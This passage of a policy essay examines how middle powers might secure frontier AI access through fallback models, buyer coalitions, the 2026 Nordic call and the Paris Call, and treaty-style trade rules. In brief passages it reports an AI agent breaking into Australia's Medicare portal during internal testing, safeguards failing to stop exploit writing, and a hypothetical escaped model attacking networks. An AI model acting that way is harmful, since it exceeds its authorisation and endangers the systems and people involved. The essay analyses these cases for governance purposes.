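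But Galileo took 14 years, and a navigation satellite works for a decade or more, whereas a frontier model can fall behind within months. A frontier project would also depend on American goods from its first day, while Europe could build Galileo's satellites itself. Even so, Europe had to launch some of them on American rockets after it lost access to Russian ones in 2022 and its own new rocket was late.

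### Which future suits which plan

The right fallback depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and colleagues use two variables: the speed of progress at the frontier, and the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. They call fast progress with a large gap "Chokepoint World". The names of their other three worlds suggest which remaining combination each one fits, and the last column gives the option each combination seems to favour.

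| Progress | Gap | World | Option it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Large | Chokepoint World | An irreplaceable place in the supply chain; a joint frontier project only if that fails |
| Slow | Large | Tiered Access | Negotiated access to the best models, with open ones for ordinary work |
| Fast | Small | Transform or Die | Rapid adoption, with software that can change models |
| Slow | Small | Adopt for Advantage | Adoption of whichever model is cheapest and good enough |

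In Chokepoint World, developers learn to prevent distillation and the United States keeps its lead in chips, so American systems get further ahead of Chinese ones. The US government then has the means and motive to restrict access to American systems. Countries that buy those systems are therefore most likely to be cut off in this scenario, which is also where an open model would be least useful to them.

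Leicht uses this to argue against "fast followers", developers that aim to stay a few months behind the leaders. He says a follower won't help if the best models become both decisive and secret, and that countries can just buy those models if they stay on sale. The June shutdown was a third case. Fable 5 was on general sale until Washington's order, and less capable models could have done most of its customers' work while it was unavailable. Leicht concedes that open followers weaken American developers' bargaining power a little, and he would support them if they didn't need a huge public project.

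Four months before the shutdown, Leicht and Dean Ball, who has advised the White House on AI, recommended a different use of public money in *The Race Worth Winning* (2026). They argue that middle powers have lost the race to build the best model but could lead in fitting AI into their governments and economies. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's summary, these countries would have to work out how to secure access through contracts and technical arrangements, reform public institutions, find a valuable place in the AI economy, and support citizens as income moves from workers to owners and from importing countries to the ones that build AI.

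The case is strong where a slightly worse model is good enough. Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) argues that this is true of most uses, from factories to healthcare and shipping. A hospital may gain more from digitising its records and training its staff than from a model released four months later, and both investments keep their value if the model changes.

Adoption's effect on bargaining power is less clear. Forethought, a research group, argues that the more a country uses frontier AI, the more it costs a company to cut that country off, but the country's own loss grows too. If the invented country doubled its use on the same terms, exclusion would cost the developer $480 million a year and the country $1.8 billion. The June order also showed that Washington may ignore the company's losses. Adoption is safer when public contracts require software to work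 with at least two models, one of them downloadable, and when hospitals practise switching models before they have to.

### The effect on catastrophic risk

A fallback protects a country's access to AI, but it can also make AI more dangerous. When the institutes tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from writing exploits or attacking the simulated network. A company that hosts a model can add filters and ban suspicious accounts. Once the weights are public, an attacker can run a private copy with no filters, and nobody can take it back.

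Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of K3's successor, K3.1 Pro. By Moonshot's own figures, the model still solved 81 percent of the problems on a benchmark called xdev-bench-hard, compared with 90.5 percent for an unrestricted version. The licence allows further training, so a skilled attacker could probably restore some of the missing ability.

The institutes found closed American models much better at hacking, but they had switched off those models' safeguards for the tests. An ordinary criminal must choose between a stronger model that may refuse his requests and get him reported, and a weaker one that won't. K3 may already be good enough for attacks on small, poorly defended networks. Leicht warns that if an open model stays four months behind the frontier, defenders will have four months to prepare for each new danger. Hospitals that take a year to update their software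 would not be ready in time.

A government that runs K3 for its hospitals adds little to this danger, because attackers can download the model anyway. Paying for a new open-weight frontier model would add more, because it would give attackers a model they could not otherwise get. The project could keep its weights closed and serve members through an API, but then members would depend on the project and on each other.

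An additional developer also adds risk. If each of five developers independently has a 1 percent chance a year of causing a catastrophe, the combined chance is about 4.9 percent. Adding a sixth with a 0.5 percent chance raises the total to 5.4 percent, and if the extra competition also raises the chance for each of the other five to 1.1 percent, the total reaches nearly 5.9 percent. Even a developer that posed no risk itself could reduce the total only by changing what the others do.

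Leicht's project would begin years behind, with members paying for every month of delay, so its managers would be under pressure to test less thoroughly. But it would give its members legal authority over training and internal use, which most buyers lack. They could require outside inspection before a model's first internal use and show American developers what that costs. They would have to write this requirement into the founding agreement, because Leicht wants governments to give the managers as much freedom as possible.

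Having too few developers is dangerous too. If everyone relies on two or three models, one hidden flaw can affect hospitals and power grids in many countries at once. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* discusses a deliberate threat: the United States or China might use a vastly superior AI to take power from everyone else. It proposes that middle powers keep enough economic and military strength to insist that such an AI refuse to help anyone do this. Unequal access has already begun. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* notes that by late May a handful of American companies had a two-month head start under the restricted releases.

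Whether another developer is worth the added risk depends mostly on how likely that abuse of power is compared with an accident, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either. A government that is more worried about accidents should avoid funding a new frontier model, but one that is more worried about abuse of power has a reason to fund it if the project is likely to reach the frontier. A failed attempt would leave those already at the frontier just as powerful.

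Restricting access can also make AI less safe. If a bank loses access to Claude and runs its own copy of K3 instead, it moves from a service that the developer monitors for misuse to a model that possibly nobody monitors. For the same reason, the fallback is less useful for demanding safety. If a government threatens to leave an American developer over poor testing and move its hospitals to a model with weaker safeguards, the developer can reply that the country's citizens would be worse protected.

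The government can address that by making its copy safer in advance. It could filter dangerous requests, keep logs, restrict what the model's agents may do on the internet, and have its own testers try to break these safeguards. Ten specialists could do a useful version of this work without Moonshot's permission. The national health service could start with patient summaries, where a mistake harms fewer people than one in a power grid.

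## The 2026 call for control of frontier AI: buyers acting together

A single country's market is too small to make developers meet an expensive safety demand, even if the country has a downloaded model to fall back on. Several countries making the same demand together might succeed. On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published a joint call for control of frontier AI. Leaders of countries including Germany and Kenya signed it, but they did not threaten to withhold anything from the developers.

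### What the leaders asked for

Støre recruited some of the signatories by text message. Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026), in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, report that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, replied within ten minutes that his country would join. In the official text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the leaders mention recent cases of AI systems breaking into real computer systems, then make requests of three groups.

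| Who should act | What the leaders ask for | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks | Who would enforce the testing, and whether internal use counts as deployment |
| Governments and regional organisations | Common standards, shared reports of serious incidents, and access to expertise and trusted evaluation in every region | Which incidents are serious, and how soon to report them |
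| UN member states | To explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds | The thresholds, and what the institution could do to a state that refuses |

The leaders ask companies for "mandatory" testing, but a company can waive any rule it sets for itself. Some government would have to impose the testing, and the leaders do not say which one. The meaning of "deployment" matters even more, because if it means sale to the public, the demand does not cover internal tests like the one in which OpenAI's agent entered Australia's Medicare portal.

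The call is not binding, creates no agency and sets no threshold, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) explains. The leaders did not ask for slower development, although the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had done so days earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (News, 2026). IAEA inspectors can check all declared nuclear material in Norway or Kenya, but in the United States and China they may visit only the civilian sites those governments offer. An AI agency with the same powers would have the most authority in countries where nobody trains frontier models.

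### Who signed

The 22 names on the official list represent 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries, perhaps by counting Finland twice. France is not on the list. Some of the confusion about this may come from President Emmanuel Macron's part in the preparations, since he was discussing AI regulation with Carney at about the time Støre was recruiting. The call stayed open to other leaders, so a later count could be higher.

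Eight of the signatory countries are in the EU: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. The other European signatories are Norway, Iceland, Moldova and Türkiye. The rest are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission, but her signature does not commit the other 19 EU members. Italy, which once blocked ChatGPT acting alone, did not sign.

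The United States, China, Britain, Japan and India did not sign either, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Taiwan and South Korea are also missing, so the Netherlands and Germany are the only signatories that make something irreplaceable for the leading chip factories. The United Arab Emirates hosts large American data centres, but it is waiting for a US decision on its main AI company, G42, and has a strong reason not to offend the Americans.

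Only five of the fifteen countries that reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview in June signed the call in September: Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain. This is weak evidence of a trade-off between access and criticism, because the June list came from one unnamed person and governments had many other reasons to sign or not.

### What followed, from New York to Paris

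The UN responded warmly but bound nobody to act. Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the call the same day, and the Security Council discussed AI on 23 September. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, then suggested that the UN consider a framework convention on AI safeguards, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). A framework convention is a treaty in which states agree on general aims and leave binding limits for later. Governments adopted one for the ozone layer in 1985, adding limits in 1987, and one for the climate in 1992, adding the first limits in 1997.

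The United States had already rejected the idea. President Trump told the General Assembly that the country would oppose any "globalist scheme of control". His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI must not drift towards global governance. China did not sign the call, but its ambassador, Fu Cong, supported a UN governance framework based on consensus. China risks little by taking this position while the United States is certain to refuse, so its support shows only that it wants to look cooperative.

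The General Assembly can start treaty negotiations by majority vote, so the United States could not veto them, though it could ignore any resulting treaty. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to pursue a global AI agreement. Chatham House reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who had not signed the Nordic call, committed Britain in his UN speech to leading that work. The G20 is a suitable forum because it includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus, so either could block or weaken a text. Only five of the call's twenty signatory countries are G20 members: Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye.

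Norway chose to work within a smaller group, the Nordic and Baltic countries. On 6 November its digitalisation minister said that frontier AI safety would be the top priority when Norway chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Ministers at the same meeting said the region relied too heavily on a few digital providers and planned to cooperate more closely on buying cloud connectivity. They did not attach safety conditions to those purchases, but a group that buys together could do so fairly quickly.

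Three days later, Macron hosted an online and in-person meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. All of the states except France had also signed in September, but fifteen of the September signatories, including Kenya, Australia and Germany, were not on the first Paris list. Britain and Japan took part but did not sign. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to overseeing models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

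The Paris text is more useful than the September one because developers signed it. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that developers promised to publish their models' known risks, admit qualified independent evaluators, and have a way to shut a model down. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who pays for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm. The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a shared format and store them in a public repository. Kenya's health ministry could use that repository even if Kenya does not sign.

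The weak point is enforcement. The signatories promise to follow safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise across a model's whole life cycle. That would include training and internal use, but OpenAI and Anthropic do most of that work in the United States, where the government has not set such standards. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power. The declaration contains no shared limits on acceptable risk, and the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Google, Meta and the US government did not sign, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion.

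### The US–China channel and the White House accord

Within days of the September call, and after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two producer states agreed to set up a hotline to warn each other about dangerous AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) also reports plans for regular talks, with the next due by November. Trump saw little reason to go further and told reporters he would "rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot".

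The American and Chinese governments have legal power over the developers, so the hotline between them could do something that no buyers' statement can. If an American model escaped and began attacking Chinese networks, a quick call might keep Beijing from mistaking this for a deliberate attack. But neither government has to pass the warning on to anyone else. Buying countries could ask for a copy of each alert, which would be very easy for both governments to provide unless it revealed something secret.

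On 29 September, Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for AI risk (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Even so, an auditor working inside a developer could see more of its unreleased models than European officials usually can.

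Google, Meta and xAI promised Trump outside audits but six weeks later did not sign Macron's text. The commitments in the two documents differ, so the comparison is imperfect. But the most likely explanation is that the US government can stop these companies from selling their models, as it did to Anthropic in June, while the governments in Paris had not threatened any action.

### What a joint threat would be worth

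Suppose a group of countries provides 30 percent of the invented developer's $60 billion revenue. At a 40 percent margin, the developer makes $7.2 billion a year in profit from them. If it sees a 20 percent chance that the group will shut it out for refusing a demand, its expected loss from refusing is $1.44 billion. At an 80 percent chance, the loss is $5.76 billion. If meeting the demand would cost $5 billion, about as much as delaying a new model worldwide for eleven weeks, the developer would give in only if it put the chance of being shut out at just under 70 percent or higher.

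A coalition is therefore most useful for expensive demands. The country that provides 1 percent of revenue cannot win a demand that would cost the developer more than $240 million. For the group that provides 30 percent, the limit is $7.2 billion, provided the developer believes the members will act together.

That belief is fragile. Suppose the group has six members that each provide 5 percent of the developer's revenue.

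| Members still in the group | Developer's yearly profit at stake | Expected loss at an 80 percent chance of exclusion | Whether it accepts a $5 billion demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $7.2 billion | $5.76 billion | Yes |
| 5 | $6.0 billion | $4.80 billion | Only if exclusion is more than 83 percent likely |
| 4 | $4.8 billion | $3.84 billion | No, even if exclusion is certain |

The developer or the US government would need to win over only one or two members. A larger group gives some protection against this. If the members provided 40 percent of revenue at the start, two could leave before the group's share fell to 30 percent.

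The real signatories are further from the target. Their twenty countries produce roughly 15 percent of the world's economic output, and including all 27 EU members would raise that to only about a quarter. AI spending does not follow output exactly, but the group in the example would probably also need Japan, Britain or India to reach the target.

The members must also be able to bear the losses from carrying out their threat. The invented country gets a net benefit of $900 million a year from models it buys for $600 million. On the same terms, the group would spend $18 billion a year on models and get a net benefit of $27 billion. It would lose that benefit by shutting the developer out, and the loss would be almost four times the developer's own. With the cheap substitute from the Kimi K3 example, the group's loss would fall to about $3 billion a year.

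Acting together reduces one kind of loss, the disadvantage a company faces when its competitors have better AI. A Spanish bank that gave up the best model would worry less if its German and Dutch competitors had given it up too, but it would still be at a disadvantage against American banks.

### Certifying countries rather than companies

The most developed proposal for backing such a call with trade restrictions dates from 2023. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify states rather than companies or models. It would set minimum standards for civilian AI and check whether each state's laws and regulators meet them. Members would refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also stop selling those states specialised chips and other inputs for AI.

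If the standard required outside inspection before a model's first internal use, a developer's home government would have to require it of all its developers to keep the certificate, even for models they never sell abroad. This would close the gap in the EU's market rules, which probably do not cover a model that a developer keeps for itself. The international body could also stay small, because national regulators would do the inspections and keep the companies' secrets.

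Trager and colleagues took the idea partly from aviation. The UN's civil aviation agency audits how well countries oversee air safety, and countries such as the United States can restrict airlines from those that fall short. Another model is the Financial Action Task Force, which publishes a list of countries with weak controls on money laundering. Banks elsewhere treat customers from those countries more cautiously. Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the Emirates, which all signed the September call, have been on that list and reformed their laws to get off it.

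In those cases, though, large economies were putting pressure on smaller ones. An AI body founded by the September signatories would need smaller economies to put pressure on the United States. If it refused the United States a certificate, its members would have to ban every import that American AI had helped produce. American engineers use AI to write software and design parts, so the ban could cover much of what the United States sells. Finance ministers would probably not enforce such a broad ban over a missing safety inspection.

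### What the Montreal Protocol's trade rules managed to ban

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-damaging chemicals, has trade rules like the ones Trager and colleagues want. It is a useful test because its members had to decide how far along the supply chain a ban could go.

| Import from a country outside the treaty | What the members did | Equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
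| The chemicals themselves | Banned them from 1990 | Access to a model, or a copy of it |
| Products that contain the chemicals | Listed refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosols and others in 1991 | Software and devices that run on a model |
| Products that a factory used the chemicals to make | Decided in 1993 that a ban was not feasible | Goods that someone used AI to design or produce |

The last row is a serious problem for the 2023 proposal. Circuit boards cleaned with these chemicals carried almost no trace that customs officers could find, and a car part designed with Claude carries no trace of the model either. A workable version would cover only models and products that call on a model while in use. That is narrower, but it still covers what the developer earns its money from.

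The protocol also addressed governments' fear of acting alone. It could enter into force only after at least 11 states, accounting for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it. A government could therefore commit early without putting its own industry at a disadvantage. The September signatories could copy this. Each could pass a law making inspection before first internal use a condition of sale, to take effect only when countries with, say, 30 percent of world output had passed the same law. Until then, the law would place almost no burden on them.

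The ozone treaty's trade ban gave countries outside the treaty a strong reason to join, and members almost never had to use it. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992. From 1990 a fund also helped poorer countries pay for substitutes, and China and India joined soon after.

But the main producers supported the ozone treaty. The United States pushed for it, and DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals, said in 1988 that it would stop producing them. Once members held most of the market and most of the supply, staying out was expensive. With AI, the largest producer opposes international control, and the likely members mostly buy the technology. They could still use the import conditions to threaten to restrict access to their markets, but they could not withhold AI itself, only some of its inputs. Withholding those would carry the same kind of risks the Netherlands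 would face if it stopped exporting ASML's machines.

Countries would also have to justify an import ban under world trade law, which allows restrictions to protect human life or essential security, but not arbitrary discrimination between countries. So the condition would have to apply to Mistral and Moonshot AI in the same way as to OpenAI.

### A proposal to prevent superintelligence

*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (Amadori, Miotti and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds humans at almost every mental task. Miotti runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns to ban superintelligence. The paper starts from the view that a race to build it could end in human extinction, a war between the great powers, or one country's dominance over all others. On this view, middle powers would lose in every case, so they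 have reason to act even against a much stronger state.

Members would begin by banning the dangerous research at home and letting one another verify the ban. They would gradually tighten trade restrictions on countries outside the agreement and offer those that join better access to AI-related goods and resources. If a state kept trying to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, then declare that they saw the effort as a threat to their survival and invoke their right of self-defence.

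This demand addresses the source of the risk because it concerns what developers train rather than what they sell. Its early steps resemble those Trager and colleagues proposed, but the last step, self-defence, can mean military force.

Inspectors might mistake an ordinary project for a forbidden one, because a data centre training a very large model looks much the same from outside whatever the model is for. Suppose members watch ten large sites, each with a 2 percent chance a year of being misjudged. The chance of at least one false alarm is then about 18 percent a year, which is tolerable if the response is a request for an inspection but far too high if it could be an attack.

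The legal case for using force is also doubtful. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs, and many governments extend it to an attack that is about to happen, but training a model is neither. A threat of force could also increase the danger by encouraging a developer to hide its work, spread it over more sites or rush to finish before anyone could stop it. Even sabotage could cut off hospitals that use the same data centre.

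The US government also would not believe the threat. None of the twenty September signatories has nuclear weapons, and eleven belong to NATO and rely on American protection. The threat would be slightly more believable if the United States or China joined the agreement, but then most of the pressure would probably come from that country's sanctions.

The verification and trade steps are still worth considering separately. A group that had already opened its own data centres to inspection would have tested the methods and could more credibly ask the United States and China to do the same. The United Arab Emirates would be the most useful September signatory to start with, because it is building five gigawatts of AI capacity.

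### Breaking ranks, retaliation and dependence

A developer or a government can weaken a coalition by offering one member better access. European governments were already asking for better access in June. At the G7 summit in France, von der Leyen told AI executives that both sides would benefit if Europeans could use the best models, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). At the same summit, Macron urged democracies to regulate advanced AI together, SecurityWeek reports. These aims would conflict only if Washington made access depend on dropping the regulation. Britain, which recently regained early testing of American models, would then have the most to lose.

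Members could reduce the temptation by promising in advance not to accept access on terms that require leaving the group. They could also promise to share any safety warnings they receive. The first promise is hard to enforce, because a member could accept a private offer and give some other reason for leaving. The conditional law would help here too, because once a parliament has passed it, a minister needs another vote to withdraw, and the press would notice.

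American retaliation is harder to answer. Trump has threatened tariffs and chip restrictions over digital rules he dislikes, and his State Department has drafted a letter against initiatives that compete with its own. Punishing twenty countries at once would cost American exporters more than punishing one, so a large group has some protection. The EU also has a law, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, that lets it respond jointly when another country uses trade to pressure a member state. Kenya has no similar protection. Unless larger members promise to replace any trade or aid it loses, Kenya would be wise to support only the demands that put less of its trade and aid at risk. Estonia and Latvia worry about losing American troops, which no trade law can replace.

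A full boycott would also be difficult because hospitals and banks use these models every day. Members could make a smaller threat by keeping the models they have and refusing to buy the next one until its developer meets their conditions. If the new model would have raised the group's spending by a fifth, refusing it would cost the developer $1.44 billion a year in profit. That equals the expected loss from a 20 percent chance of total exclusion, and the developer is more likely to believe the smaller threat because no hospital would have to switch anything off. A loss of that size would justify a delay of about three weeks. The threat would fail against a developer that retires its older models soon after releasing new ones, so buyers would need contracts that keep the old model running.

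Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch, objects that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he wants the EU and the United States to enforce the laws they already have, including those against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. He is right that this would be faster, but Kenya would have to wait for prosecutors in Brussels or Washington to act. The September call at least gives Kenya a text to build on.

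### Leicht's case against regulating from outside

Anton Leicht objects more broadly. He thinks pressing developers from outside achieves little and now provokes Washington, so he wants middle powers to work on deployment instead. The response to the September call fits much of his argument. By December, no developer was known to have delayed a model because of the call, and Washington had openly opposed its main idea.

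However, Leicht does think middle powers have some leverage, since his $500 billion project relies on their threat to withhold supplies. The disagreement is therefore partly about what to ask for. Leicht would use the leverage to get chips for a rival to the American developers, which Washington has an obvious reason to refuse. The same countries might meet less resistance if they asked for prompt incident reports or an inspection before first internal use, because those demands would leave the American lead almost intact.

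Work on deployment also does little about the danger that prompted the leaders' statement, because rules for buying AI do not cover unreleased models like the one behind the Medicare breach. Better security on government websites might have stopped that agent, and Leicht's approach allows for this, but such security cannot protect a country against every unreleased model.

His warning about backlash is a good reason to choose demands carefully. A group of buyers could begin by asking developers to report incidents, including those involving unreleased models. This might cost a developer a few million dollars a year. Washington would find it awkward to impose tariffs over this demand, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both told Australia's parliament they would welcome it as law. The group could ask for inspections later, once it had a fallback model ready and enough members to continue if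 two left.
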